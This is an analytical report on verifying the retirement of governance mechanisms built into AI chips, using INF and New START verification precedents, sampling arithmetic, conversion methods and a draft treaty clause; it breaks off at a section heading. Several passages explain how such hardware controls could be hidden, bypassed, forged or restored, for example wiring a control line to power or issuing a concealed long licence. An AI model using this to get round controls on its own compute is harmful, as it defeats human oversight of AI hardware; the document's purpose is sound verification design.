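Suppose a share f of the chips on the list are bad, meaning that they still have a working control. The chance that one randomly chosen chip is good is 1 − f, and the chance that all n chips in a sample are good is (1 − f)ⁿ. Inspectors who want a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad chip need this to be no more than 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − f)

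To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad chip, inspectors have to test 299 randomly chosen chips if 1 per cent of the fleet is bad, or 2,995 if 0.1 per cent is. As a rule of thumb, the number to test is about 3 divided by the fraction of chips that are bad. The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so 299 chips would also be enough for a fleet of a million if 1 per cent were bad.

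The formula breaks down when bad chips are very rare. With only ten among 100,000, it gives almost 30,000, which is too many, because it ignores the fact that inspectors never test the same chip twice. If they test n chips out of N, each bad chip has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping, and the chance that all ten escape is close to (1 − n/N)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

n ≈ 100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10)) ≈ 25,900

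That is more than a quarter of the fleet. If the test destroys the chip, no owner will agree to it.

Tests can also miss bad chips. If a test catches 90 per cent of them (an assumed figure, not a measured rate for chip imaging), the share of chips that are bad and fail the test is 0.9 × f. When 1 per cent of chips are bad, the required sample rises from 299 to 332, or to 2,995 if the test catches only one bad chip in ten. A mediocre test can therefore be good enough if it is cheap to repeat, but only if its misses are independent, because a test that cannot detect a particular control will miss it in every chip.

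If all 299 chips pass, the inspectors have shown that they would probably have found a bad chip if there were 1,000 or more. If there were 500, they would still have had a 22 per cent chance of missing them all. A clean result therefore does not show with 95 per cent certainty that the mechanism is gone.

The outsiders therefore have to decide how many bad chips they could tolerate. Ten would not give A much hold over B's industry unless they ran something vital, so B's government might accept a sample that reliably detects 1,000, or 100. It might also worry that A had concentrated the bad chips in one place, such as a laboratory that does military work. Assuming the twelve data centres are of equal size, inspectors would need to sample about 294 chips from each, or roughly 3,500 in all, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a bad chip at any one centre where 1 per cent of the chips are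 bad.

### Shared designs and selected chips

These sample sizes assume that A cheats on only some chips, but A could instead hide a control in the design. A factory makes every chip of a given version from the same set of masks, the stencils that define its circuits, so a control in the masks will be in every one of those chips. In the formula, f is then 1, and inspectors need only one chip to look for the control. They would want a few more in case one is damaged or somebody makes a mistake, but with so few they can take each chip apart and spend months on it. Their success depends on the quality of the examination, because if they can't recognise the hidden circuit in one chip, they are unlikely to recognise it by examining more.

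A might cheat on selected chips without changing their design, for example by leaving a key in the memory of 100 chips or skipping the step that disables the licence check on them. Taking apart five chips would almost certainly miss this, so the inspectors need large samples. Some of the tests may be much quicker than taking a chip apart, such as reading the firmware version or running a chip past the end of its last licence. A sensible inspection would combine a thorough examination of a few chips from each version with a quick test of several thousand.

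A could try to evade inspection by having a second set of masks made for 1,000 chips and giving those chips the same version number as the rest. An outsider who trusted the version number would examine five ordinary chips and conclude that the whole version was clean. To catch this, inspectors need the factory's records of every mask set it used and a fast way to compare a larger sample with the few chips they have studied closely.

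### Drawing the sample and guarding it

All of this arithmetic depends on every chip having the same chance of selection. If A picked the sample, it could supply 299 clean chips whatever the state of the others, and if it merely knew the selection in advance, it could clean those chips in time. The outsider therefore has to control the choice. Where there are several outsiders who distrust each other as well as A, they can draw the sample jointly:

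1. A publishes the final list of chips and can no longer change it.
2. A, B and C each pick a secret random number and publish its hash, which commits them to the number without revealing it.
3. All three reveal their numbers, and anyone can check them against the hashes.
4. A public program combines the numbers and uses the result to select serial numbers from the list.

As long as one party picks its number at random and keeps it secret, nobody can predict or control the selection. A party that expects an unfavorable draw might refuse to reveal its number, so a refusal should count as a failed inspection.

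Getting hold of the selected items can be harder than selecting them. In South Africa, the inspectors wanted a random sample from thousands of waste drums stored on a hill. Perricos told PNNL that the last drum in the last row was difficult to reach and that there were cobras. In a data centre, a selected chip may be running a customer's job, and the owner will offer the one next to it. If inspectors accept substitutes, a cheating owner can put the bad chips wherever it will have a good excuse for not producing them. Inspectors should count an unavailable chip as a failure until the owner produces it.

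Once the draw is public, A also knows which chips to swap or clean. Inspectors should already be at all twelve sites, ready to disconnect the selected servers from the network within minutes, so that nobody can send a command that erases a hidden control. They would then read each chip's serial number, have it prove its device identity if it still can, and photograph the fine scratches and marks on its package. The chip would go into a numbered, sealed container that representatives of both sides would sign and accompany to the laboratory. There they would check the seal and compare the chip with the photographs before testing starts. In the 1990s, the IAEA was using electronic seals that recorded when somebody had opened them, according to PNNL.

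B and C may not trust each other's laboratories. If the test destroys the chip, inspectors can draw twice as many chips as they need and keep half under joint seal so that another laboratory can repeat the test. They should also keep the right to draw more chips without notice, because after a single announced inspection A would know that the remaining chips would not be tested.

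## Destroying the hardware in front of inspectors

Once the parties agree on a list of chips, the most direct way to retire the mechanism is to destroy the hardware that contains it while outsiders watch. Nobody appears to have done this with an AI chip, so the closest guide is the INF Treaty, which covered ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Between 1988 and 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of these missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. Arms controllers call this elimination, which means making an item permanently unusable, usually by destroying it under agreed procedures.

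### From the list to the signed record

The two governments exchanged the numbers, locations and technical characteristics of everything the treaty covered when they signed it, and they updated the figures every six months, according to the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. They also had to report each elimination within 48 hours. Without a starting total, an inspector who watched a missile burn would not have known how many were left.

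The owner then moved its missiles to a few designated sites and gave 30 days' notice before destroying any. Under the treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987), an inspector from the other side confirmed the type and number of items immediately before the work began, and could ask to see inside the launch canisters. The timing matters because an owner with a few days between the check and the destruction could substitute a dummy. If the crew planned to burn a missile stage, an inspector also had to keep it in sight from a preliminary check until the burning ended.

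In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie, the general in charge of the American inspection agency, describes leading the American team at the first Soviet elimination, in the summer of 1988. At Kapustin Yar, a missile test site east of Volgograd, the Soviets opened both ends of a canister so that his inspectors could measure the missile and confirm that it was an SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads. After such a check, the inspectors usually moved back to a safe distance and watched the crew blow up the missile. They then had to return to make sure that nothing was left.

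At an air base in Arizona, Soviet inspectors found canisters 20 inches shorter than the ones in the treaty's photographs, according to Harahan's official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*. They wondered whether the Americans had more models of cruise missile than they had declared. After asking about the difference and hearing the explanation, they did not treat it as a violation. Chip inspectors should expect similar mismatches, since manufacturers often revise a circuit board without changing the product's name. It would help if the parties exchanged photographs of every revision beforehand.

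Each side could choose its own equipment, as long as it achieved the result the protocol required. The Americans bolted the rocket motors of their Pershing missiles to a stand, burned off the fuel and crushed the casings, and they sawed their cruise missiles in half. The Soviets blew up most of their SS-20s but launched 72 of them. The protocol limited the value of these launches as flight tests by barring the owner from collecting flight data, except unencrypted data for safety, and from using the missile as a target for an interceptor.

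Afterwards, the leader of the inspection team and a representative of the owner confirmed in writing what the crew had destroyed. This made it hard for either government to dispute the count later. Richter adds that the reports had to be factual. Inspectors could record an ambiguity, and the other side could add comments, but only the governments could judge whether anyone had broken the treaty. Two officers who disagreed about what an ambiguity meant could therefore sign the same report.

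### Why the cuts had to miss the joints

For launchers and many other parts, the protocol called for cuts "at locations that are not assembly joints". An assembly joint is where the manufacturer fastened two parts together, for example with bolts. If a crew takes a launcher apart at its joints, every part stays intact and a mechanic could reassemble it elsewhere. If the crew cuts through solid metal, the owner has to weld the pieces or make new ones, which takes longer, and a weld across a load-bearing beam is likely to be weaker and easy to see.

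Many of the cuts also had to leave two pieces of roughly equal size, so that an owner could not slice a few centimetres off one end and keep a nearly complete part. Both rules make the destruction harder to reverse.

The SS-20's launcher is especially relevant to chips because part of it could survive. It was a vehicle with a mechanism on top that raised and fired the missile. The crew had to remove this mechanism and cut its components in two, then cut its mountings off the chassis, along with at least 0.78 metres of the chassis behind the rear axle. The protocol did not require them to cut up the rest of the vehicle, but the vehicle no longer had anywhere to attach another launching mechanism.

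### The missing warheads

The protocol let the owner remove the nuclear warhead device and the guidance elements before a missile reached the elimination site, so inspectors saw the crew crush a front section without its nuclear explosive. Either country could keep the warheads because, as Richter notes, the treaty had no provisions for counting, verifying or dismantling them.

This was a large gap, but it did not defeat the treaty's purpose, because a warhead needs something to carry it. The treaty banned new missiles of these types and placed inspectors at a missile factory in each country. Either country could still put the nuclear material into a weapon that the treaty did not cover.

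### Removing a guarantee processor

In Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG design, the guarantee processor could be a plug-in card, a replacement for the network card, a chiplet (a small piece of silicon placed beside the main one), or a block of circuits within the accelerator (the AI chip itself). A technician can remove either kind of card without touching the accelerator.

Pulling out a card separates it at an assembly joint, so somebody still has to destroy it. Sawing it into equal halves would follow the INF rule but could miss the security processor, which might be only a few millimetres across and which a technician could solder onto a new board. The cut has to go through the silicon, including any memory that stores keys. The simplest way to be sure of this is to shred the whole card into pieces smaller than the chips on it.

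Owners would want to keep the slot, unlike the Soviet crews, who also destroyed the launcher's mountings. If the guarantee processor had replaced the network card, the accelerator would need an ordinary network card in that slot to communicate with the rest of its cluster. The owner should buy the card from a supplier the controller has no influence over, because it could contain a new mechanism.

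Removing the secure enclosure is riskier, because breaking into it may permanently disable the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest that large capacitors could send a damaging surge through the chip, or that an electrical pulse could ignite a reactive material on its surface. A battery would keep the sensors working with the power off. In another version, the chip unlocks firmware that the accelerator needs with a secret key derived from the enclosure's physical properties, so breaking the enclosure also locks the firmware.

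The controller would therefore have to disarm each enclosure or supply unlocked firmware before anyone opened it, and the owner would have to rely on the controller's instructions. If disarming failed on 1% of the 100,000 chips in the example, the owners in B would lose 1,000 chips. They should insist on testing the process on a few chips first. If each enclosure held a whole rack of 72 chips, only about 1,400 enclosures would need opening, but each failure could destroy 72 chips.

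Even a successful removal may leave part of the mechanism behind. One of Petrie and Aarne's options puts thousands or millions of antifuses into the accelerator's own silicon. An antifuse is a tiny gap in a circuit that a high voltage permanently closes, and closing enough of them would ruin the chip. Shredding the enclosure destroys the sensors meant to trigger the antifuses, but the antifuses remain in the chip. An inspector watching the shredding cannot see whether another circuit could still trigger them.

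This method does not work if the whole mechanism is inside the accelerator. The governing circuit shares its silicon, and probably its power supply, with circuits that the owner wants to keep, so a drill, beam or electrical surge strong enough to reliably destroy the governing circuit could easily ruin the chip.

The owners in B can shred the cards themselves, in their own buildings, where a swap would be difficult. This gives them an advantage over the INF inspectors, who had to watch a rival destroy its own property. But it is hard for the owners to know whether they have shredded the whole mechanism, because a circuit board's appearance reveals little about what it does. Missiles, by contrast, "have a very obvious physical signature", as Lajoie put it.

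State C fears an early release, so the most valuable step for it is the inspection just before destruction. This is the last chance to check whether the enclosures are intact and the processors still enforce their limits, because nobody can tell from the pieces of a card whether it was working the day before.

### Modules, a sample or every chip

The cost depends mainly on how many AI chips the parties destroy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, puts 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips at about $500,000, roughly $31,000 each. At that price, the 100,000 chips in the example are worth about $3.1 billion. This figure shows only the rough scale of the cost, because it uses a 2025 price for a chip that is no longer new.

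If removing each card took half an hour and a technician's time cost $100 an hour, labour for the whole fleet would come to $5 million. If every accelerator also needed an ordinary network card at $1,500, that would add $150 million.

| Items destroyed | Approximate cost | What inspectors can confirm | What they leave in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 governing modules | $5 million, or $155 million with new network cards | Nobody can use these modules again | Any control inside the accelerators |
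| A random sample of 299 chips | $9 million, plus laboratory work | Whether these chips match the declared design, if a laboratory examines them | The mechanism on the other 99,701 chips |
| All 100,000 chips | $3.1 billion | Nobody can govern or use these chips again | Any chips missing from the list |

Destroying the modules is the best option if the mechanism is in them, but it takes time, which could reopen the dispute over a head start. With ten technicians at each of the twelve data centres, removal would take about ten weeks, and the first chips they freed could run without limits for most of that period. The INF negotiators had a similar problem, because an SS-20 carried three warheads and a Pershing II only one. They limited each side to deployed launchers for 171 warheads near the end of the elimination period, which for the Soviets meant 57 SS-20s, as Harahan explains.

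B and C could likewise agree to free equal amounts of computing power each week, or to leave every freed chip switched off until the last module was gone. If a chip loses its value evenly over four years, each idle day costs about $21 per chip, or $2.1 million for the whole fleet. The average chip would wait about five weeks, bringing the total to nearly $80 million.

Destroying a sample, such as the 299 chips calculated earlier, provides evidence about the rest of the fleet only if somebody examines the chips first. Scher and Thiergart suggest a related check on newly made chips, in which a small group of experts from each country would confirm that a random sample matched the intended design. The group would need strict security to avoid leaking the design. A perfect result could show that A had described its mechanism honestly, but it would not retire the mechanism, which almost every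 chip would still contain.

Destroying every chip leaves the least room for dispute, and it suits a treaty meant to reduce computing power. But the owners in B wanted to be free to use their chips, and they would lose the whole fleet. They might accept destroying old chips. B could use its chips under a weaker form of retirement and shred them once they were no longer worth running, losing little. However, B could not offer this proof during the years when the chips mattered most.

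A cheat also has more reason to swap whole chips, because a working accelerator is worth much more than a broken one. The 17,000 chips that the factory rejected in the earlier example could serve as substitutes, since a crushed reject looks the same as a crushed working chip. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) warns that somebody could divert chips while falsely reporting that they had been melted. It proposes allowing data-centre chips only in certain places, including dedicated elimination facilities, and considers storing them for a period before elimination. Inspectors could use that time to compare serial numbers. Just before destruction, they should switch on each chip, have it prove its device identity and then keep it in sight until it enters the shredder.

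The draft treaty has a useful rule against false claims of scrapping. A chip that its owner reports as out of service still counts as functional until it is destroyed under oversight, after which the owner receives a certificate of destruction.

### What survives the shredder

The signing key is the closest counterpart to the removed warhead. A keeps it in its own country, so shredding hardware in B's data centres does not affect it. A key is also easier to hide than a warhead, because it is a number and A can make perfect copies. After the modules are destroyed, A could still use the key to sign licences or firmware for the 300 missing chips, or for any circuit left in the accelerators that accepts its signatures, so A has to give up its signing power separately.

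The designs would survive too. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be open source, so copies of the design would be on computers around the world, and nobody could show that all of them had been deleted. This is less serious than a surviving key, because A would still have to manufacture new modules and get somebody to install them in B's data centres.

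## Disabling the mechanism on chips that stay in use

If the mechanism shares a circuit board or a piece of silicon with a processor that the owners want to keep, A would have to disable it in place instead of shredding it, and leave the chip running. Arms controllers use the term "conversion" for removing one forbidden capability from an item that stays in service. The fullest precedent is New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces from 2011 until February 2026. It let both countries convert bombers and submarine launch tubes instead of destroying them, but they never agreed on whether the United States had done its conversions properly.

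### What New START required

The treaty allowed each country 800 missile launchers and nuclear-capable heavy bombers, including those not in active use. A launcher or bomber stopped counting once its owner had eliminated or converted it. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate, explains how the two differ. To eliminate a bomber, a crew cut off a wing or the tail, or cut the fuselage in two. The cuts avoided the assembly joints, as in the INF Treaty. The pieces then lay in the open for 60 days so that the other side's satellites could photograph them, and no inspector needed to visit.

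A converted bomber kept its wings and went back to work with conventional weapons, so a satellite picture proved much less. The treaty therefore set several conditions:

1. The owner had to make the bomber incapable of using nuclear weapons.
2. The method had to be one whose result the other side could confirm.
3. When the owner converted the first item of a type, it had to exhibit that item, demonstrate the method and point out the features that distinguished it from an unconverted one.
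4. Each converted bomber then had to stay on the ground at a viewing site for 30 days, where the other side could inspect it.

A submarine with converted launch tubes likewise had to be available at its base for 30 days. Inspectors could later check that nobody had undone the work. At a base with both kinds of B-52H, for example, they could choose up to two of the converted bombers to examine again.

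The owner could choose its conversion method. The treaty listed some, such as modifying the weapons bays and the attachments for weapons under the wings, but the owner could also develop its own and tell the other side after starting work. The two sides would discuss any questions in a joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, and the owner would demonstrate the method there. The owner could keep using the method in the meantime, so the other side could question a conversion but not reject it.

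### The bombers and the launch tubes

The United States converted 41 of its B-52H bombers to conventional-only use between 2015 and 2017, according to *After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026). The best public description of the work is in a Russian letter of complaint quoted in TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. Technicians removed the "nuclear code enabling switch", which the crew presumably needed to arm a nuclear weapon, and fitted a plate to block it. They also removed an interconnection box and cable connectors, and capped the loose wire bundles.

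The US Navy disabled four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its 14 Trident missile submarines, 56 tubes in all. Its crews appear to have removed the gas generators, which push a missile out of its tube, and bolted the covers shut. The other 20 tubes on each submarine could still launch missiles.

On 5 February 2018, the day the treaty's limits took effect, Russia said it could not confirm that either conversion had made the weapons incapable of their nuclear role. The United States had declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers, and adding the 97 disputed ones would have raised the total to 897. Russia also objected that the United States had left four missile silos off the count by calling them "training silos", a category the treaty did not contain. The United States replied that the silos were replicas and could not launch anything.

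On the bombers and tubes, the United States replied that the treaty required incapability and did not mention irreversibility. If Russia worried that somebody would put the parts back, it could keep sending inspectors for as long as the treaty lasted.

The treaty's wording gave the Americans a good case that the tubes were incapable of launching missiles, since a tube with no gas generator can't eject one. The treaty also listed shortening or narrowing each tube until no missile fitted, which would have been much harder to undo, but it let the owner choose a less drastic method.

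Russia had a better case on confirmation. Scappatura and Tanter think its complaint about the bombers was that the two sides had no agreed way to check whether certain electronics in the weapons bay worked. An inspector could see a plate and some capped wires, but not whether the arming code could reach the weapon another way. The treaty counted empty launchers, and Russia could also argue that a tube is much like an empty launcher if it needs only a new generator and its cover unbolted.

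Both governments could be right, because a bomber that is incapable today could be made capable again by next month. The treaty did not specify how long a conversion had to last or how much work it should take to reverse. It had a suitable test for weapons damaged in accidents, which came off the count only if they were beyond repair, but the negotiators did not apply that test to conversions. The American analysis explains that "beyond repair" includes damage so expensive to fix that repair would be impractical.

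The two governments reportedly considered a joint statement setting out their disagreement but never issued one. Russian officials wanted the matter settled before any extension of the treaty, but in 2021 the two sides extended it for five years with the dispute still open. The inspections on which the American reply relied then ended. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) records that Russia had refused American inspections and meetings of the commission since 2022, and declared the treaty suspended in February 2023. The United States proposed an emergency meeting in March 2023, but Russia declined. In December 2023, the Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future* (2023) still noted that returning to the treaty would let Russia pursue its complaint.

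Russia therefore gave up the forum where it could have pressed its case. But its conduct also showed the weakness of the American reply, since an assurance based on future inspections lasts only as long as both sides allow the inspections.

### The B-1B, which caused less trouble

The United States also converted its whole fleet of B-1B bombers, and Russia's 2018 complaint did not mention them. This could be because the negotiators had agreed special rules for the B-1B in advance. The Americans had to exhibit a converted aircraft within a year of the treaty taking effect. Once they had converted the whole fleet, Russia could visit one of two bases each year and check up to three aircraft. The B-1B was also easier to inspect than the B-52H, because inspectors did not have to tell converted aircraft from nuclear-armed ones parked beside them.

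Evidence that Russia positively accepted the result is weak. *Khôi phục khả năng mang vũ khí hạt nhân cho B-1B Lancer*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Soha, says that Russian inspectors regularly checked these bombers and confirmed compliance. A statement from the Russian government would be much stronger evidence.

Soha also reports that the Pentagon has developed external pylons that would let the B-1B carry nuclear cruise missiles, and is considering restoring the aircraft's nuclear role. If so, the Air Force could restore the capability without fully reversing the old conversion. Checking that the original parts were still missing would not reveal this.

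### After the treaty expired

New START expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Congress had already passed a law in December 2024 that authorises the Air Force to restore the nuclear role of the converted B-52Hs, though Scappatura and Tanter read it as permitting this rather than requiring it. If the Air Force uses this authority, it has to start within 30 days of the treaty's expiry and finish by the end of 2029. Of the 41 converted bombers, 30 are in the active fleet, ten are in long-term storage, and one was lost in an accident.

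Restoring nuclear capability to some B-52s would be cheap. *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million* (Albon, 2024) reports the service's estimate for about 30 aircraft, which comes to $150,000 each. An official in the B-52 programme office called the work "relatively easy" and thought technicians could probably do it during planned maintenance. Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot at an air-power think tank, gave a likely reason, which is that the wiring is probably still in the aircraft and the missing parts could be put back. The Air Force's figure does not support an earlier warning from Adam Smith, a senior Democrat in the House of Representatives, that the price would be high.

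The estimate covers only the aircraft. A B-52H can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so the 46 bombers that kept their nuclear role could already carry 920. Scappatura and Tanter put the number assigned to the force at about 500. Converting 30 more bombers would increase the force's capacity by 600 missiles but would not increase the number of missiles available.

No order to reconvert the bombers appears to be public. Soon after the treaty expired, the bombers' command told TWZ that it could convert the entire fleet "if directed by the President", but the government had announced no plan to do so. In September 2026, Sputnik Brasil reported in *EUA dependem de B-52s envelhecidos enquanto Força Aérea luta para acompanhar as demandas* (2026) that a campaign to get more B-52s ready to fly aimed in part to expand the fleet's nuclear capacity. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and the remark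 could refer to reconversion or to making more of the existing nuclear bombers available.

### Disconnecting a guarantee processor

Nobody appears to have converted a governed AI chip, so these lessons apply only by analogy. The United States also kept the bombers it had converted, and Russia had to ask to see them, whereas B keeps the converted chips and can examine them on any day without a treaty. The American argument about continued inspection is therefore more convincing for B than it was for Russia, though State C would still need B's permission to look.

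Taking out the code-enabling switch corresponds to disconnecting the guarantee processor. With a chip, though, cutting the connection is likely to stop it working. If the accelerator kept running whenever it lost contact with the guarantee processor, an owner could escape the rules by cutting a wire, so a sensible designer would treat silence as an order to stop. The conversion therefore has to replace the missing permission, and how to do this depends on the design:

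- **A simple control line.** Suppose the accelerator runs as long as the voltage on one line stays high. A technician can cut the line and connect the accelerator's end to the power supply through a resistor. The accelerator will then always have permission to run.
- **A signed message.** If the accelerator expects a fresh signed message every few seconds, a fixed voltage cannot imitate it. A has to supply accelerator firmware that no longer waits for the message, and the owners then have to trust that firmware.
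- **A network connection.** If all the accelerator's data passes through the guarantee processor, cutting the connection isolates the chip until the owner fits an ordinary network card. If the processor is soldered to the board or built into the silicon, it may be impossible to bypass.

Whatever the design, A would first have to disarm the secure enclosure so that a technician could reach the connection.

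The capped wires in the B-52H show the risk of doing too little. If a technician only unplugs the guarantee processor, somebody can plug it back in. If the technician also drills out a length of the copper track that carried the signal, A would have to bridge the gap by hand. Filling the empty connector with hard resin would serve the same purpose as the inhibitor plate. These steps cost little, but the technician needs a drawing of every layer of the board to avoid cutting something else.

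### Marks, seals and exhibitions

TWZ notes that nuclear-capable B-52Hs are easy to recognise by a pair of prominent antennas on the rear fuselage. A visible difference like this helps with counting, but it proves little about the wiring inside. A green sticker on a converted chip module would have the same weakness, since anyone can print one. A mark left by the disabling work itself would be better. If the technician drills through the board where the control line ran, an inspector can shine a torch through the hole and see that the line is gone.

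State C could use a seal to avoid repeated dismantling. New START had a similar arrangement for bombers sealed against the weather in desert storage. Russian inspectors could look inside the weapons bays of one aircraft of each type and put tamper-proof seals on the bays. At later visits they only had to check that the seals were intact. C's inspectors could examine a converted module, seal a transparent cover over the cut and return a year later to check the seal. Someone could still restore the control through a part of the module that the cover did not protect.

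The exhibition works well for chips because a factory makes thousands of the same module. Before converting the fleet, A would convert a few modules of each type and show them beside unconverted ones, as the treaty required for the Trident tubes. Each revision of the chip, the circuit board or the firmware should count as a separate type, since a control line may run elsewhere in the next revision.

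A demonstration on chips has to convince outsiders, whereas a New START exhibition did not have to convince anyone. The outsiders should therefore be able to choose the modules, take them apart and try to restore the mechanism using A's drawings. If their engineers restore it in 20 minutes with a piece of wire, everyone will know that the method is too weak before A has used it on 100,000 chips. If they still have not restored it after a month, that is useful evidence, though it covers only the routes they thought of.

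Chip owners could avoid most of the cost of the 30-day viewing period by leaving the chips running, promising not to move them, and switching off only those that inspectors choose. A bomber had to be grounded to stay in place, but a chip can work without leaving its rack. Switching off all 100,000 chips for 30 days would cost about $63 million in idle time, at the earlier estimate of $2.1 million a day.

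### Ranking the methods

The table ranks four ways of disabling the mechanism by what it would cost A to undo them on the whole fleet. It assumes that labour costs $100 an hour and a new guarantee processor $500. The repair times are guesses that an exhibition could replace with measurements.

| Method | How A could reverse it | Cost for 100,000 chips | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the firmware | Sign a new release and get somebody to install it | Almost nothing | Owners, if they can read the new code |
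| Unplug the guarantee processor and fit a removable bypass | Reconnect it, 10 minutes per chip | $1.7 million | Owners, if they control access to the racks |
| Drill out the control line and fit a soldered bypass | Repair the board, 30 minutes per chip | $5 million | Owners, because the work would take months |
| Drill out the line, then remove and destroy the processor | Make and fit a new one, 2 hours per chip | $70 million | Owners, and probably the firms supplying the parts |

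A one-time fuse inside the chip might be harder to undo than any of these, but an owner can't check it with a torch.

Repairing the drilled boards would cost about as much as the Air Force expects to pay for its 30 bombers. A government could easily afford either, so A's main obstacle is still getting into B's data centres.

The table also assumes that A has to undo the same work that its technicians did. In general, A will take whichever route is cheapest:

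reversal cost = the lowest, over all routes, of (the cost of every step on that route)

Adding steps to one route raises the cost of reversal only until another route becomes cheaper. Suppose restoring the guarantee processor would cost $700 per chip, but the accelerator's own firmware could also check licences. A could then restore control with a signed update for almost nothing, despite the hole in the board. The B-1B's reported pylons would be another such route. Physical disconnection is therefore worth the effort only if A also loses the ability to sign firmware that the accelerator will accept.

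### A clause that avoids the dispute

The New START rules left out how hard a conversion should be to reverse, who decides whether it is good enough, and what happens when the treaty ends. A retirement agreement could deal with all of these in a few paragraphs:

1. **Scope.** The controller shall disable every function that lets anyone except the owner observe, restrict or stop a listed chip, whatever name the function has.
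2. **Standard.** A chip counts as converted only if a skilled team would need at least two hours of physical work on that chip, and a new part to replace one that the conversion destroyed, to restore any such function. The team may use the controller's designs and tools, and any signing key that still exists.
3. **Exhibition.** Before converting other chips of a type, the controller shall convert ten that the outsiders choose. The outsiders may dismantle them and try to restore the function.
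4. **Acceptance.** Within 60 days, each outsider shall accept the method in writing or give technical reasons for refusing. A panel that the parties appointed beforehand shall rule on any refusal within another 60 days. Until the method passes, every chip of that type counts as governed.
5. **Changes.** If the controller changes the method, it shall hold a new exhibition.
6. **Duration.** The ban on restoring the function continues after the agreement ends. Owners may open, test and photograph their chips at any time.

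The standard replaces the bare word "incapable". The figure of two hours per chip is only an example, but for 100,000 chips it would mean 200,000 hours of work, or a year for 100 people. Only the last method in the table would meet the standard, and only once A could no longer restore control by signing an update. The scope paragraph is there because of the training silos. Without that paragraph, A could keep a licence check by renaming it a maintenance feature.

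Acceptance is the hardest part to negotiate. New START gave the other side no veto, which let the Americans keep using a method that Russia disputed. With a full veto, though, C could keep B's chips under limits by rejecting every method. A panel with a deadline prevents this, as long as A, B and C can find engineers they all trust.

A might also refuse to sign anything this strict. According to Scappatura and Tanter, Gunzinger described the B-52H conversion as "a hedge against future uncertainty", and its low reversal cost made it a good hedge. If A wants to be able to restore its mechanism, the parties would do better to agree on a suspension, with terms for ending it, than to call the arrangement a retirement and argue later about what that meant.

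## Testing a chip once it can no longer vouch for itself

Retirement usually ends with A erasing the chip's attestation key, since a working key would leave part of the root of trust in place. The chip can sign one last report before A erases the key. Once the key is gone, outsiders have to rely on how the chip behaves, what fits in its memory, how fast it works and what passes over its connections.

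### The last signed report

A retirement routine could run in this order:

1. An outsider sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The routine deletes the licence check and installs firmware whose source code A has published.
3. The chip signs the random number together with the hashes of the firmware it now runs.
4. The routine erases the attestation key.

If A is honest, the report shows that this chip completed step 2 after the outsider sent the number. An owner who expects 100,000 reports but receives 99,940 knows that 60 chips need attention.

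The report cannot cover step 4 because the chip needs the key to sign it, and the absence of signatures afterwards does not prove that the key is gone.

The report is also true only of the moment when the chip signed it. *A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation* (2022) deals with this problem in DICE, a scheme that fingerprints a microcontroller's firmware at startup. TOCTOU stands for "time of check to time of use", and an attacker who changes the code between the check and the use can leave a valid but outdated report. A verifier can ask for a newer report from a chip in service but not from a retired one, so a report signed on 1 March is no evidence of the retired chip's state on 2 March.

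If A issued the device keys, it could have forged the report. It may have kept copies of the keys from the factory, and with a copy it could use a laptop to sign the outsider's random number and the hashes the outsider expects, without the chip. Even without a copy, a manufacturer could create a new key and certify that it belongs to that chip.

Erasing the key also makes it harder for inspectors to tell on a later visit whether they are looking at the same chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying a chip by small physical differences instead. In the test, processing units across the chip race to increment a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it differs slightly from one chip to the next. A random seed sets which threads take part and how long they wait, so a recorded response can't be reused when the seed changes.

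Tee and Happel ran this on 24 of Nvidia's H200 GPUs, at about three seconds a run, and matched 98.8 per cent of the fingerprints to the right GPU. Using the better of two runs raised this to 100 per cent. An error rate of 1.2 per cent would mean about 1,200 mistakes in a fleet of 100,000, and telling 100,000 chips apart should be harder than telling 24 apart. They have not yet established whether the fingerprints survive transport, restarts and changes of temperature. If they do, B could record them between steps 3 and 4, while a signature still connects each chip to its identity. A fingerprint would then help inspectors recognise a chip, but not determine what it is running.

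### Running the chip without permission

The simplest test of a licence timer is to let the licence run out. The owner disconnects a sample of converted chips from every network, so that A cannot renew their licences, and keeps them running for more than 90 days. The chips should do real work during the test, because the timer might count computation instead of days.

A few unconverted chips should run beside the converted ones as a control. If they don't stop when their licences lapse, something is wrong with the test, and the converted chips' success means little. Losing the use of the earlier sample of 299 chips for 90 days would cost at most about $565,000 at $21 per chip per day, and less if the owner has work for them that needs no network.

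A could still pass this test dishonestly by hiding a ten-year licence in the last update. The chips would run on day 91 and stop a decade later. Inspectors can reduce this risk by wiping the chips' memory before the test, unless the licence is stored somewhere they can't erase.

Another test is to run a job that the old rules blocked. Some rules apply only to large clusters, so a test on one chip may never reach the limit. Suppose the old rule stopped any training run above 10²⁴ operations, and a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. One chip would take about 32 years to reach the limit, but 1,000 chips sharing the job at full speed would take about 12 days. The testers therefore have to borrow a sizeable part of a data centre.

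The owner can also write a small piece of firmware that A has never seen and try to install it. If it runs, the chip no longer needs A's approval. But a chip that accepts firmware from anyone also accepts it from A, and from criminals. It is better to replace A's public key with the owner's, then check that the chip runs firmware the owner has signed and refuses an old release that A signed. Petrie and Aarne note that several components of an accelerator typically have their own firmware, so the owner needs to repeat the test on each.

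### A command that nobody can guess

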